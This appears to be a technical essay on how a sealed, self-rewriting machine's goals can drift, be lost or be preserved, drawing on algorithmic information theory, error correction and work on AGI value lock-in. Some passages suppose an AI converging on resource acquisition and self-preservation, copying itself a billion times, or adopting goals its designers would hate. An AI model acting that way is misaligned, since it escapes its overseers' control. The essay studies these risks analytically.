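K(n) grows without limit, so a closed system could in principle reach any goal if it ran for long enough. Suppose the starting state lacks 100 bits of the information needed to specify U*, so that K(U*|S_0) is 100 bits. Once the machine holds U* where a short program can read it, K(U*|S_n) is a small constant, so by the triangle inequality K(n) must be at least 100, ignoring constants. Every number below about 2^87 has a complexity of less than 100 bits, since 87 + 2 log 87 is just under 100. The machine therefore needs at least 2^87 rewrites, which would take about 4.9 billion years at a billion per second. For the 1,000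 independent wishes of the original building, the minimum is about 2^980 rewrites.

The omitted constants matter a lot for a goal as small as 100 bits, since the program for f could be longer than that. Using the sealed machine's own instruction set as the description language reduces this problem, because f then adds nothing to the description's length and the loop adds only a few instructions.

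The counting argument involves no constants, but it requires a probability assumption. Suppose the designers choose U* with 100 fair coin tosses after the case has closed. A deterministic machine has at most n + 1 goals in n rewrites, so the probability that U* is ever among them is at most (n + 1)/2^100. For a billion rewrites, that is less than one in 10^21. The machine would need about 2^99 rewrites to have an even chance of reaching U*.

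Even if the machine reached U*, it could not detect this. Suppose it counts through all possible goals, holding each for one rewrite. To stop at U*, it would need a test that accepts U* and rejects every earlier candidate. If S_0 contained such a test, a short program could run the machine from S_0, apply the test after each rewrite, and print the first goal that passed. K(U*|S_0) would then be a small constant rather than the assumed 100 bits. So a state that lacks 100 bits about U* also lacks any usable test for it. A person who opens the case at exactly the right moment supplies the missing information, because S_0 and the step number together determine U*.

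An example from Vereshchagin shows how far complexity can eventually rise. A machine stores a number m, runs all programs of up to m bits side by side, and adds the output of each one that halts to a list. Only finitely many of them ever halt, so the list eventually stops changing. It then contains every string with a complexity of m bits or less. The list's own complexity must be at least about m, because a short program could use the list to find the first string missing from it, which has a complexity above m.

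For m = 1,000, the machine starts with little more than the number 1,000, which takes fewer than 20 bits, and ends with a memory whose complexity is about 1,000 bits. This is consistent with the bound only because completing the list takes more than 2^900 rewrites. Again, the machine gets no signal when the list is complete, and the programs still running at that point will run forever. The machine gains mathematical information about which programs halt, so its memory still contains nothing about the tenants' wishes unless those wishes somehow depend on which programs halt.

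### Random changes

If the sealed machine has a source of random bits, it can overwrite its whole list of goals with them in a single rewrite, so there is no useful limit on goal complexity. Goal information is much harder to gain from random bits.

The chance that a random process reaches U* depends on how much information about U* the starting state lacks. Grünwald and Vitányi show that if a computable random process turns x into z with probability p, then p is at most a constant times 2^−K(z|x). This is because likely outcomes have short descriptions. Suppose a process that starts from S_0 produces a particular goal with a probability of at least one in a million. At most a million goals can be that likely, so a program given S_0 and the process can list them, and about 20 more bits pick out the right one. If a goal takes 100 bits to specify given S_0, a single run therefore produces it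 with a probability of at most about 2^−100, or one in 10^30, apart from the constant.

The constant covers the description of the random process, including the number of rewrites if the designers fix it in advance. They could encode information about U* in that number. But if they choose it without regard to U*, a longer run helps only by allowing more guesses. A machine that makes a fresh 100-bit guess at every rewrite has less than a one in 10^21 chance of guessing U* at least once in a billion rewrites. This is no better than counting through the possibilities in order, and the machine still couldn't recognize a correct guess.

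Partial success is more likely, and Levin's second inequality limits it. Let z be the outcome of a computable random process that starts from x, and suppose the system keeps both. In Vereshchagin's statement, the average of 2^I(⟨x,z⟩:y) over all outcomes z is at most 2^(I(x:y) + c), where ⟨x,z⟩ is the pair. Because the average is of an exponential, this result is much stronger than a limit on the average gain. A limit of 1 bit on the average gain would still allow a random rewrite to gain 100 bits one time in a hundred. Under Levin's inequality, a 100-bit gain multiplies the exponential by 2^100, so its probability is at most about 2^−100.

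*Algorithmic Statistics* and Gács give similar inequalities for a process that keeps only its output. Levin also stated a version for infinite sequences, and according to Vereshchagin, nobody had published a proof of its random part before 2019.

Selection among random changes can get around this limit only if the fitness function comes from outside the system. When Mahoney asked for a model of self-improvement, he ruled out genetic algorithms, in which agents change at random and an external fitness function they did not choose determines which survive. If the fitness function is part of S_0, mutation and selection together are one more random process that starts from S_0, so Levin's inequality applies to the whole process. The population may become very well adapted to the fitness function, but S_0 already contained that function. If the tenants score each variant by how comfortable they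 feel, every score is outside input and the system is no longer closed.

### Small gains and large effects

These bounds limit how much new information a goal can contain, but not how different the new goal is in practice. A deterministic machine that rewrites itself a billion times has at most a billion and one goals, a tiny fraction of the 2^1000 possible lists for the building, but the mathematics doesn't require the later goals to resemble the first.

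Reversing every preference takes only a few bits, as with the list of opposite wishes, and less drastic errors can take just as few. Suppose a rewrite shifts the list by one place, so that each room gets the temperature meant for the room next door. A short program can undo the shift, so the machine loses essentially no goal information. But because the wishes follow no pattern, about 500 of the 1,000 tenants now get the wrong temperature.

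Replacing any goal with a simple one also requires little new information. In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Yampolskiy postulates that self-improving systems will converge on similar goals because of basic economic drives such as acquiring resources and preserving themselves. This is speculative, and the bounds are compatible with it but don't support it. A goal such as "acquire as many resources as possible" may have a very short description, so a machine that can already represent resources could switch to it with almost no new information.

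A new goal can be complex as well, provided that its content is already somewhere in memory. The relevant limit is

K(U_n|S_0) ≤ K(n) + K(D) + c,

and any passage in an 8-gigabyte memory is within about 72 bits of S_0, because two addresses are enough to find it. Often the cost is lower still, since an instruction like "use the longest file" needs no addresses. If a system starts out with a large library of human writing, that library probably describes thousands of goals in detail, including many that its designers would hate. The system could adopt one of them in a single rewrite. Its goal would then be entirely different and perhaps far more complex than before, even though the state as a whole had gained almost nothing.

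A small increase in information can also accompany a large increase in capability. In the 2008 discussion, McCabe pointed out that the Kolmogorov complexity of a billion PCs is probably within a few orders of magnitude of a single PC's, while their usefulness and potential thinking capacity differ by much more. If the PCs are identical, describing them all takes only a description of one PC and the number of copies, which adds at most about 40 bits. A sealed program that found room to copy itself a billion times would pursue its goal on a vastly larger scale, while its description would grow by the same small amount.

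## How goal content is lost and how it can be preserved

Ignoring a constant, a billion rewrites can add at most about 40 bits to a sealed machine's goal information, but a single rewrite can remove all of it. The instruction "fill the memory with zeros" is very short, and it works however much the memory held. Conditional complexity, which Gács called a one-sided distance, measures this asymmetry. A short program can turn S_t into a blank memory, but a program that turns the blank memory back into S_t must contain all the information that was in S_t.

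The machine can't undo such a loss, because the limit on gains applies from any starting point. If it erases the 1,000-room list and everything else in memory that bears on the tenants, it is in the same position as a machine that never had the list, and it would need at least about 2^980 rewrites to recover it. The designers could restore the list from a backup, but that would be outside input.

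### Many-to-one and reversible updates

A rewrite destroys information when it turns two different states into the same state. *Eclectic Notes on Uncertainty, Information, and Classical Dynamics* (2024) defines a process as logically reversible if and only if it is an injection, meaning different inputs always give different outputs. Erasing a bit fails this test because 0 and 1 both become 0.

Suppose the building has only ten rooms, so the goal is a list of ten lines, each setting one room to 18, 20, 22 or 24 degrees. There are 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible lists. If all are equally likely, the list holds 20 bits of information about what the designers entered.

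| Update | Old lists that give the same new list | Bits left |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting: copy line 6 onto line 7 | 4 | 18 |
| Merging: change every 20 to 18 and every 24 to 22 | 1,024 | 10 |
| Lossy compression: set every room to the average of the ten | up to 116,304 | about 3.9 |
| Reversible: put the lines in the opposite order | 1 | 20 |
| Reversible: swap 18 with 24, and 20 with 22 | 1 | 20 |

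The last two updates lose nothing, although they may make most of the tenants uncomfortable.

A program can also merge states without explicitly erasing anything. When two branches of a program jump back to the same instruction, the machine's state may no longer show which branch it came from (Bennett, 2011, *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*). Copying, by contrast, can be reversible. If y is blank, the instruction y := y + x copies x into y, and y := y − x undoes it.

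Bennett adds that one can reprogram any deterministic computation as a series of reversible steps, provided it saves a copy of its input. In a machine that works this way, losses obey the same kind of limit as gains. A program can run f backwards n times to recover S_0 from S_n, so applying Levin's inequality to the reversed process gives

I(S_n:U*) ≥ I(S_0:U*) − K(n) − c.

Like the upper bound on goal information, this is a short derivation from Levin's theorem. It covers the whole state, so it doesn't guarantee that the machine still acts on what it retains. A reversible rewrite could, for example, swap the list of goals with an old log file.

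### Loss through noisy copying

Real memory sometimes flips a bit that no instruction told it to change. Suppose that at every rewrite each stored bit flips with probability e, independently of the others, and let q_n be the chance that a given bit is wrong after n rewrites. The bit is wrong after the next rewrite if it was wrong and didn't flip, or was right and did:

q_(n+1) = q_n(1 − e) + (1 − q_n)e.

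Rearranging gives 1 − 2q_(n+1) = (1 − 2e)(1 − 2q_n). Since q_0 is zero, the quantity 1 − 2q_n starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e at each rewrite, so

q_n = (1 − (1 − 2e)^n)/2.

For an error rate of one in a million, this gives:

| Rewrites | Chance that a bit is wrong | Information left per stored bit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 0.01 | 0.92 bits |
| 10^5 | 0.09 | 0.56 bits |
| 10^6 | 0.43 | 0.013 bits |
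| 10^7 | 0.50 | about 3 × 10^−18 bits |

A machine that rewrites itself a billion times a second completes a million rewrites in a millisecond. By then the 1,000-room list carries about 13 bits of information about the tenants' wishes and matches them in about 568 rooms, compared with 500 for a random list. Goal complexity doesn't fall, because a list full of random errors still takes about 1,000 bits to describe.

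Reversible rewriting can't repair this damage. *Limitations of Noisy Reversible Computation* (Aharonov, Ben-Or and colleagues, 1996) defines the information in a memory as its number of bits minus its entropy, and proves that one round of random flips leaves at most a fraction (1 − 2e)^2 of it. A reversible step changes neither the number of bits nor the entropy, so it recovers none of the lost information. After about 6.2 million reversible rewrites at this error rate, an 8-gigabyte memory would retain less than one bit of information about its original contents, however it encoded the goal.

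In *Reversible cellular automata in presence of noise rapidly forget everything*, Taati (2021) proved a similar result for grids of cells that all update at once by a local rule. A region n cells across becomes indistinguishable from pure noise after a number of steps proportional to log n. Taati concludes that reliable computation on such a grid seems to require some irreversible steps.

### Majority voting

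The simplest such step is a majority vote. The machine stores three copies of every bit and, at each rewrite, sets all three to the majority value. The result is wrong only if two or three copies flip in the same rewrite, which happens with probability 3e^2(1 − e) + e^3, or about 3e^2. If e is one in a million, that is about 3 × 10^−12 per rewrite. After a million rewrites, the chance that a given bit is wrong is about 3 in a million, compared with 0.43 for a single copy.

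Voting is itself a many-to-one update. Three copies of a bit can form eight patterns, and the vote turns four of them (000, 001, 010 and 100) into 000 and the other four into 111. It preserves the information about the goal by destroying the information about which copy flipped.

Three copies only delay the loss. After 10^12 rewrites, which take about 17 minutes, a bit is almost as likely to be wrong as right. Niesen, Fragouli and Tuninetti (2007), in *On Capacity of Line Networks*, proved a general version of this for messages that pass through a long line of noisy links. If the relay at each link decodes and re-encodes the message in blocks of a fixed length, then as the line grows without limit, the only information that gets through is what a code of that length could send over a single link with no chance of error. If every bit has some chance of flipping, no such code exists and nothing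 gets through. But information can keep flowing at a steady rate if the block length grows just with the logarithm of the line's length.

For the sealed machine, this means that a few extra copies go a long way:

| Copies | Chance of error per bit per rewrite | Chance of a wrong bit after a year | After the age of the universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 × 10^−12 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 10^−17 | 0.23 | 0.5 |
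| 7 | 3.5 × 10^−23 | 10^−6 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 1.3 × 10^−28 | 4 × 10^−12 | 0.05 |
| 11 | 4.6 × 10^−34 | 1.5 × 10^−17 | 2 × 10^−7 |

With eleven copies, the chance of any error in the 1,000-room list over the age of the universe is about 1 in 5,000, assuming the vote never fails and the copies flip independently.

### Why correction needs energy

According to Landauer's principle, a machine that erases information must increase entropy elsewhere, usually by giving off heat. *Energetic Costs of Subspace Quantum Error Correction* (2026) applies this to the record of detected errors, which a device must erase before reusing the memory. Removing an entropy of ΔH from memory at temperature T takes work of at least k_B T ΔH, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and ΔH is in nats. At room temperature, this minimum is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per bit.

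For the 1,000-room list in three copies, at a billion rewrites a second, new errors add about 64 million bits of entropy per second. Removing them takes at least about 2 × 10^−13 watts, far less than any real computer uses. But the machine must either remove this entropy or store it. If it instead kept a compressed record of every correction, which would make the voting reversible, the record would fill 8 gigabytes in about 18 minutes.

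Aharonov and colleagues describe how a machine can work without an outlet for a limited time. To run for d steps, it begins with 3^d copies of each bit, and each step uses up two thirds of the remaining copies. Running for 20 steps requires about 3.5 billion copies of each bit.

*Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) compares error correction to a refrigerator because it uses free energy to remove entropy from the data. Some kinds of noise also help remove entropy. *The Fundamental Memory Ceiling of Noisy Quantum Reservoirs* (2026) reports earlier results on quantum computers that receive no fresh bits after the start. If noise randomizes the memory, they can compute only for a time logarithmic in the memory's size. If idle parts tend to relax into a known state, the time can be exponential in the memory's size, because those parts supply clean memory. *Comment on 'The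 aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019) points out that, in the most physically realistic models of computation, running at a finite speed generates entropy in addition to that from error correction.

So a machine that receives no data must still take in energy to keep its goal in noisy memory over long periods. Electrical power and blank memory carry no information about the tenants' wishes, so the limits on what the machine can gain still apply.

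### The telephone theorem

John Wentworth's Telephone Theorem, named after the party game in which players whisper a message down a line, describes which information survives a long chain of steps. Let M_0, M_1, M_2, ... be a sequence of states, each of which depends only on the one before. By the data processing inequality, the information that M_n carries about M_0 never increases as n grows. Since it also can't fall below zero, it approaches a limit, and the loss per step shrinks towards zero.

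According to the theorem, the surviving information lies in some feature of the state that each step passes on with a probability approaching 1. In the game, the length of the message may survive even when the words don't. In a sealed box of gas, the positions of the molecules soon can't be predicted from the starting state, but the total energy and the number of molecules stay the same. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's research programme, includes a formal proof of the theorem.

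In the machine that votes, each step passes on the majority value, though no single copy is reliable between votes. *What is it that makes the concept of “pencil” a good abstraction?* connects survival with redundancy more generally, using the example of a gear. The gear's rotation can be measured from any part of it, but the small rattling of one part gives no information about a distant part. The information that survives a long chain is the information that the system repeats in many places.

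*A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* objects that the theorem applies only to infinite chains, and that its conclusion isn't the limit of any sensible statement about finite ones. This matters for a machine that runs for a finite time. The data processing inequality gives only a weak result for finite chains. If the state starts with 1,000 bits about the tenants, it can't lose more than 1,000 bits in total, so at most 10,000 rewrites can each lose more than a tenth of a bit. The unprotected list never loses more than about 0.02 bits in one rewrite, yet it is nearly worthless after a million rewrites. To keep most of the information over n rewrites, the average loss per rewrite has to be well below 1/n of the initial total.

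In ordinary conversation, unlike in the game, a listener who misheard can ask the speaker to repeat the message. The theorem still holds for a machine that can check back in this way if each link in the chain is the machine's complete state, because that state already includes anything the machine could consult later. Models trained on the output of earlier models form a similar chain, with each model as a link.

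### What error correction protects

Voting protects the bits in memory from accidental flips, but not from changes made by the machine's own program. If a rewrite puts a new list into all three copies, voting then preserves the new list as reliably as it preserved the old one.

It also doesn't protect the interpretation of the bits. The goal U_n depends on the whole state, including the code that reads the list. If a rewrite replaces the thermometer routine with one that reports in Fahrenheit, all the stored copies stay intact, but a line containing "22" now makes the machine aim for about −6 degrees Celsius. The designers could also store several copies of the reading code and forbid changes to it. But the meaning of the list may depend on a large part of the program, and the more of it they freeze, the less the machine can modify itself.

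### Storing goals for millions of years

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed case that goals could last for very long periods. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. It argues that AGI would make it feasible to preserve complex values without losing any information, and to build institutions that competently pursue those values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. It mainly covers feasibility and says little about whether anyone would do this.

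The proposal is to store an interpreter of the goal along with its text, because text alone leaves too much out. For example, nobody can now determine what the Bible's writers would have thought about dilemmas that new technologies create. An institution could store whole minds, either emulations of human brains or AI systems that had studied the goal and its edge cases at length, and question them when something new came up.

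Such a mind would be a very large file, but keeping it intact looks feasible. In reply to a reader's question, Finnveden estimated how much redundancy would keep a petabyte (8 × 10^15 bits) intact for a billion years. He used a failure rate for ordinary computer memory of 1.5 × 10^−11 per bit per day and assumed one majority vote a day. A single unprotected bit has a 0.4% chance of never flipping in that time. With three copies of each bit, the petabyte would still pick up about a million errors. With five, it has a 99.99% chance of surviving without any. To guard against accidents such as earthquakes, Finnveden adds five separate sites, each with a 0.1% chance of failing on any day, and staff who replace a lost copy within a day. This gives about a 99.96% chance that at least one site is working at all times. Five copies at each of five sites take 25 times the original storage, which is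 a lot for all of a civilization's data but manageable for a few crucial files.

Computation also needs protection from errors, since a stored mind has to run to answer questions. Forethought relies on results going back to John von Neumann in the 1950s, which show that the error-corrected version of a computation with w operations needs only about w log w operations.

These methods work only on digital data, because majority voting needs a small set of discrete values to choose from. Errors must be roughly independent. A meteor that hits a computer damages every bit at once, and no error-correcting code within that computer can help, so the copies must be far apart. Finnveden's scheme also requires a working civilization to supply electricity and replace old hardware. The institution must want to preserve its goal.

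Error correction does nothing about changes that result from correct processing, and Forethought itself raises this as the main objection. An AI system that acts in the world has to learn, and if its goals are spread across its heuristics and habits of thought, as human values seem to be, learning might shift them. Voting among stored copies of a bit works because the copies are supposed to be identical. When copies of a mind have learned different things, a disagreement between them doesn't show which one has drifted, because some differences are expected.

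The suggested safeguards are to reset systems often to a tested state, to restart an original copy whenever a difficult decision comes up, and to take a majority vote among systems with different backgrounds. Resetting is the most convincing, because it restores the system from stored bits that error correction can protect. But someone has to brief the restarted copy on events since it was stored, and the briefing could influence its judgement. Voting removes only drift that is effectively random. If the same argument would change the values of most of the systems, their errors aren't independent, and adding more systems doesn't help. For such cases, Forethought suggests that a sufficiently conservative institution could keep its systems away from those arguments, even if this meant halting progress in philosophy.

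Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe the argument about storing information as solid and the one about preventing drift as less certain, because they can't identify and exclude every possible source. They also accept some outside limits, including hostile alien civilizations and the eventual end of usable energy. Holden Karnofsky is more tentative in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "Most important century": Lock-in* (2021). He finds lock-in plausible but lists it as a weak point in his argument about the importance of this century, partly in response to criticism from the blog Overcoming Bias.

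Forethought is most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because that is compatible with complete stagnation. An institution willing to give up economic growth and new technology could avoid most of the learning that might change its values. To remain stable for a trillion years, the institution would have to leave Earth before the Sun destroys it, which would take significant technological progress.

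## What computation can change when no information enters

Error correction can keep a stored goal intact, but the machine also has to work out what the goal requires. Suppose the designers of the computer that controls the heating in 1,000 rooms encrypted the list of tenants' wishes before they closed the case. They left the encrypted list and the public key in memory, but not the private key. The public key contains a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two primes, and any program that finds the primes can decrypt the list.

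The machine's initial state contains all 1,000 bits of goal information, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity. A short program could try every possible divisor, find the primes and decrypt the list, so K(U*|S_0) is a small constant. But trying the divisors one by one could take about 2^1024 divisions. Faster methods exist, but until one finishes, the machine might as well set every room to 22 degrees, which suits about 500 tenants. Once it has the primes, it can satisfy all 1,000, even though no data has entered and the complexity of its memory has hardly changed.

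Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on running time, so a system with no outside input can greatly change what it knows and does, and perhaps what it pursues, while its complexity barely changes.

### The argument that closed systems cannot become more intelligent

A more mathematical argument related to Mahoney's 2008 case against self-improvement relies on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. No program can solve it for all programs. A solver may succeed for every machine up to some size, but that size can't exceed the solver's own complexity by more than a small constant. According to this argument, a closed system can't extend the range of mathematical problems it can solve because it can't raise its complexity by more than about log n, so an AI needs a rich stream of observations to become smarter.

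In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky replied that this confuses a necessary condition with a sufficient one. Solving every problem up to size N requires a complexity of about N, but raising a solver's complexity, which can be done by adding random bits, doesn't necessarily let it solve more problems. The upper bound is also far above what any real solver could reach. Yudkowsky would be astonished if a Turing machine with 500 states solved the halting problem for all machines of up to 50 states.

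His main example is a program of about 400 bits, running with unlimited memory, that generates a whole universe. Life evolves there, develops science and spreads between galaxies, eventually forming a vast network of superhuman minds that exchange information. The program then displays a message across the sky with a problem to solve and a threat to destroy the universe if the answer is wrong. Everything this civilization has learned still amounts to about 400 bits of complexity. By this measure, both the programmer and a single mind inside the civilization may be more complex than the whole civilization, but it would be odd to call either more powerful.

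Yudkowsky traces the civilization's mathematical ability back to the physics in its program. Each belief came from updating on some event, using rules that earlier minds had adopted. The first minds got their rules from natural selection, which keeps what works and which followed from that physics. Looking at a real sky would have taught them where they were, but not much more mathematics, because a closed system with enough memory can write out every sensory experience it could have, along with its own reaction to each.

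The example needs enormous memory and time, and nobody has written such a program. The reason to believe one exists is that the laws of physics seem to be short. The example therefore refutes the logic of the argument but doesn't show what a sealed computer of ordinary size could achieve. Yudkowsky also concedes that a self-improving mind without senses shouldn't be able to work out Busy-Beaver(100), a number that depends on which Turing machines with 100 states eventually halt. He adds that such a mind running on a laptop might be far more limited in practice.

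By 2024 the argument had resurfaced on Twitter. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes most of it from a user called Anton:

1. Intelligence is the ability to predict the world correctly from the available information.
2. A more intelligent program must have a higher Kolmogorov complexity than a less intelligent one.
3. A program cannot output another program more complex than itself.
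4. Therefore no program can output a more intelligent successor.

The third step is true, apart from the small increases that de Blanc's machine allows. The second is false. According to the reply, an ideal predictor can be short, since it needs only a prior (its starting probabilities) and a rule for updating on evidence. A bad predictor can have almost any complexity, because a full description of it has to specify exactly how it goes wrong. One commenter gives the example of predicting the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. A program that stores a hundred data points and draws straight lines between them is more complex than one with the equation for a parabola and a few starting values, but predicts less well.

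Another commenter defends Anton by assuming that the first program is the shortest one that predicts as well as it does. Any better predictor must then be at least as long, since a shorter one would contradict that assumption. This is correct, but it doesn't rule out a successor of the same length or a few bits longer. It also applies only if the first program contains nothing superfluous, which is unlikely for the first self-improving AI that people write.

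Another comment on *Contra Anton* uses the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned go by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. AlphaZero has essentially the same Kolmogorov complexity after one game of self-play as after 10^20 games, because the source code for the two versions differs only in the about four characters that specify the number of games. But the version that has already played 10^20 games is much better for anyone who wants to play go today without waiting for those games to finish.

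The same commenter accepts one part of Anton's argument, that an AI can't learn the result of a hidden coin toss by building a smarter successor. But self-improvement doesn't depend on learning such things. An AI that has been told the axioms of mathematics still has many theorems left to prove from them.

Self-play also needs a standard that distinguishes better play from worse. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, point out that the rules of go and the definition of winning stay fixed however much the player changes. AlphaZero receives no data, but its current estimates can't change who won. Zenil and colleagues consider it much harder for a system to improve across many fields, because it would also have to improve its own evaluator and might treat agreement with its own judgments as proof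 that they are correct. If a machine can rewrite its goal, the goal is part of that evaluator. Computation can make the machine better at pursuing a fixed goal, but if the goal changes too, there may be no fixed standard by which the later machine is better.

### Information for observers with limited time

Two programs can have access to the same information and still differ in how much of it they can use. Zenil and colleagues illustrate this with a memory in which one cell, chosen at random, contains a 1 and the rest contain 0. With 1,024 cells, the memory holds 10 bits of information about the position of the 1. A program that has time to check half the cells gains 5.5 bits on average, and one that checks none gains nothing. The data processing inequality limits both programs to 10 bits.

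Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, turn this dependence on computing time into a measure of information. Let X be a random string of n bits, and set a time limit T(n). A model of X is a program P that can do two things within the limit: draw a sample from a probability distribution, and compute the probability P(x) of any given string x. Among all such programs, let P* be the one that minimizes

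|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over X. The sum is the length of a description in two parts, which consists of the program and then the particular string, encoded with the help of the program's probabilities. This gives two quantities:

- Epiplexity, Epi_T(X) = |P*|, is the amount of structure an observer with time T can find in X.
- Time-bounded entropy, H_T(X) = E[log 1/P*(X)], is the amount that still looks random to that observer.

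Three sources of 10,000 bits show how these differ from Shannon entropy for an observer limited to polynomial time, meaning a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length:

| Source | Shannon entropy | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ones | 0 | small | about 0 |
| Fair coin tosses | 10,000 bits | small | about 10,000 bits |
| Pseudorandom generator with a random 256-bit seed | 256 bits | small | about 10,000 bits |

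The last row illustrates a theorem. Let G be a pseudorandom generator that stretches a random seed of k bits into n bits, so that no polynomial-time program can tell its output from coin tosses with more than a tiny advantage ε. Finzi and colleagues prove that

n − 2 − nε < H_poly(G(seed)) ≤ n + c

and that the epiplexity of the output is at most c + nε. A companion theorem shows that applying G raises the time-bounded entropy by more than n − k − nε − c, which is about 9,744 bits in the example if the small terms are left out. The proofs assume that such generators exist, which is a standard conjecture in cryptography.

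A deterministic step can create information for an observer with limited time, but not for one with unlimited time. With unlimited time, an observer could try all 2^256 seeds of a secure pseudorandom generator and work out which strings it can produce. A polynomial-time observer would need a program that gives those strings higher probabilities than others. That program could also tell the generator's output from coin tosses, which is impossible by the definition of such a generator. The best description that can be computed in polynomial time therefore treats every output bit as random. The step is easy to perform but hard to reverse, and a short, fast program for reversing it would limit how much information the step could create.

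These theorems cover only random-looking content, which is of little use. The evidence about structure comes from experiments. Finzi and colleagues trained language models on cellular automata, rows of cells in which each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Given a random row of 64 cells, the model had to predict the row 48 steps later. Rule 15 produced simple periodic patterns that the models learned quickly, so time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were both small. Rule 30 produced rows that the models never learned to predict, which means high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Under rule 54 the models kept improving slowly as they found more patterns, and epiplexity was high. The models had the starting row each time, so they lacked only the computation. The sealed machine also has its own starting state, so this experiment is closer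 to its position than the hidden-seed example is.

Even reordering data can change how much structure a learner finds in it. Models learned more structure from records of chess games when the final position came before the moves than when the moves came first, and they were later better at judging which side was ahead. A machine with no outside input could reorder its own files the same way.

More computing time can also reduce the structure an observer needs. In another experiment with rule 54, models that predicted the final row directly had to learn a growing collection of patterns and how they collide. With enough computing power, a model that worked through the intermediate rows did better, probably because it had learned the short rule. The measured epiplexity then dropped sharply. Similarly, a computer that controls heating may need thousands of rules of thumb about valves and draughts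 if it has little time per decision, while a faster one could work from the laws of heat flow. The slower computer would contain more learned structure, although both pursue the same goal.

Epiplexity is therefore a poor measure of goal content. A machine could extract a lot of structure from its own computations and still have no information about the tenants. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity doesn't indicate whether the structure is useful for any particular task, and their estimates depend on how well they trained the networks. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) adds that epiplexity measures the structure available in principle, not what a learner acquires in a finite time.

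### Logical depth and the slow growth law

The log n bound counts only the bits needed to write down the number of rewrites, so it doesn't rule out a quick answer to a problem that takes a million years to solve. Charles Bennett's notion of logical depth rules this out by taking running time into account. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), he defines an object as d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps is compressible by at least s bits. Any explanation in which the object arose in fewer than d steps therefore contains at least s bits of unnecessary assumptions.

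A string of ones is shallow because a short, fast program can print it. A sequence of coin tosses is also shallow, because the shortest program for it contains the sequence and prints it. A complete table of perfect chess moves would probably be deep. A short program could compute it by searching every possible game but would take extremely long, and a fast program would have to contain much of the table already.

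Under Bennett's slow growth law, a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. Bennett (1994) illustrates this with a bottle of sterile nutrient. The second law of thermodynamics would allow the nutrient to turn into a culture of bacteria, but this doesn't happen without a first bacterium. Such complexity can grow slowly, as it did over geological time. Doty and Moser (2007), in *Feasible Depth*, proved slow growth laws for two restricted versions of depth, one based on polynomial-time computation and the other on finite-state machines.

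Depth can be high even when Kolmogorov complexity (K) is low. Bennett imagines replacing every random accident in the Earth's history with the output of a pseudorandom generator. The resulting plants and animals would have very low K but about the same depth as real ones.

The tenants' list is shallow, since it has no pattern. But Bennett also defines depth relative to another object, and the list is deep relative to the encrypted memory if every near-minimal program for decrypting it is slow. In that case the machine can't recover the list in an hour of rewriting, except by luck. This limits how fast a machine can work out what its goal requires, but it doesn't protect the goal, because erasing or reversing the list takes a single quick step. The limit is also hard to apply, because nobody can prove that an object is shallow, and proving that one is deep takes exponential effort.

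### Discovering a goal or changing it

Decrypting the list doesn't change the machine's stored rule, which is still to match the temperatures in the encrypted file. On most accounts of goals, the machine has clearly discovered what its rule requires, because the rule already determined the new settings. Someone who inferred the goal from behaviour might conclude that it had changed, since the machine used to heat every room to 22 degrees and now heats half of them to 18.

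Conflicts within a goal are less clear. Suppose a second rule requires rooms that share a radiator to have the same temperature, and 200 pairs of tenants who share one disagree. The machine could always choose the cooler setting, or always favour the lower room number. Either policy takes only a few bits to specify, so the limits on information allow both. But if the designers would have judged each case on its merits, with no pattern that the machine could compute from S_0, their answers contain 200 bits it doesn't have, and it will probably agree with them in only about 100 cases. Applying a rule for settling conflicts is a discovery if the original goal included that rule. Otherwise, the outcome depends on some other feature of the program, and it is hard to see what the machine could have discovered.

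A machine may also come to describe the world in new concepts. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world, or ontology, and that then adopts a better model in which those things may not exist. For example, an agent that models the world with classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, so it is not obvious how the agent should rank outcomes. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. Observation often prompts such a change of model, but a sealed machine could also make one by finding a better theory of the data it already has.

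De Blanc translates states rather than the goal itself. Let U assign a value to each state of the old model O_0, and let φ map states of the new model O_1 to states of O_0. Then U(φ(x)) gives a value to every new state x. Since one new state may correspond to several old ones, φ gives probabilities over old states. De Blanc chooses φ, together with a map in the other direction, so that each model can simulate the other as closely as possible. The maps should preserve what each action does and what the agent would see.

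De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can tell only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The best map his program found matched each old end to the same end of the new corridor and divided the new middle position almost equally between the two old inner ones. The translated goal gave a value of 1 to the new right-hand end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect. He presents the method as a starting point, since it covers only models with finitely many states and is too slow for large ones.

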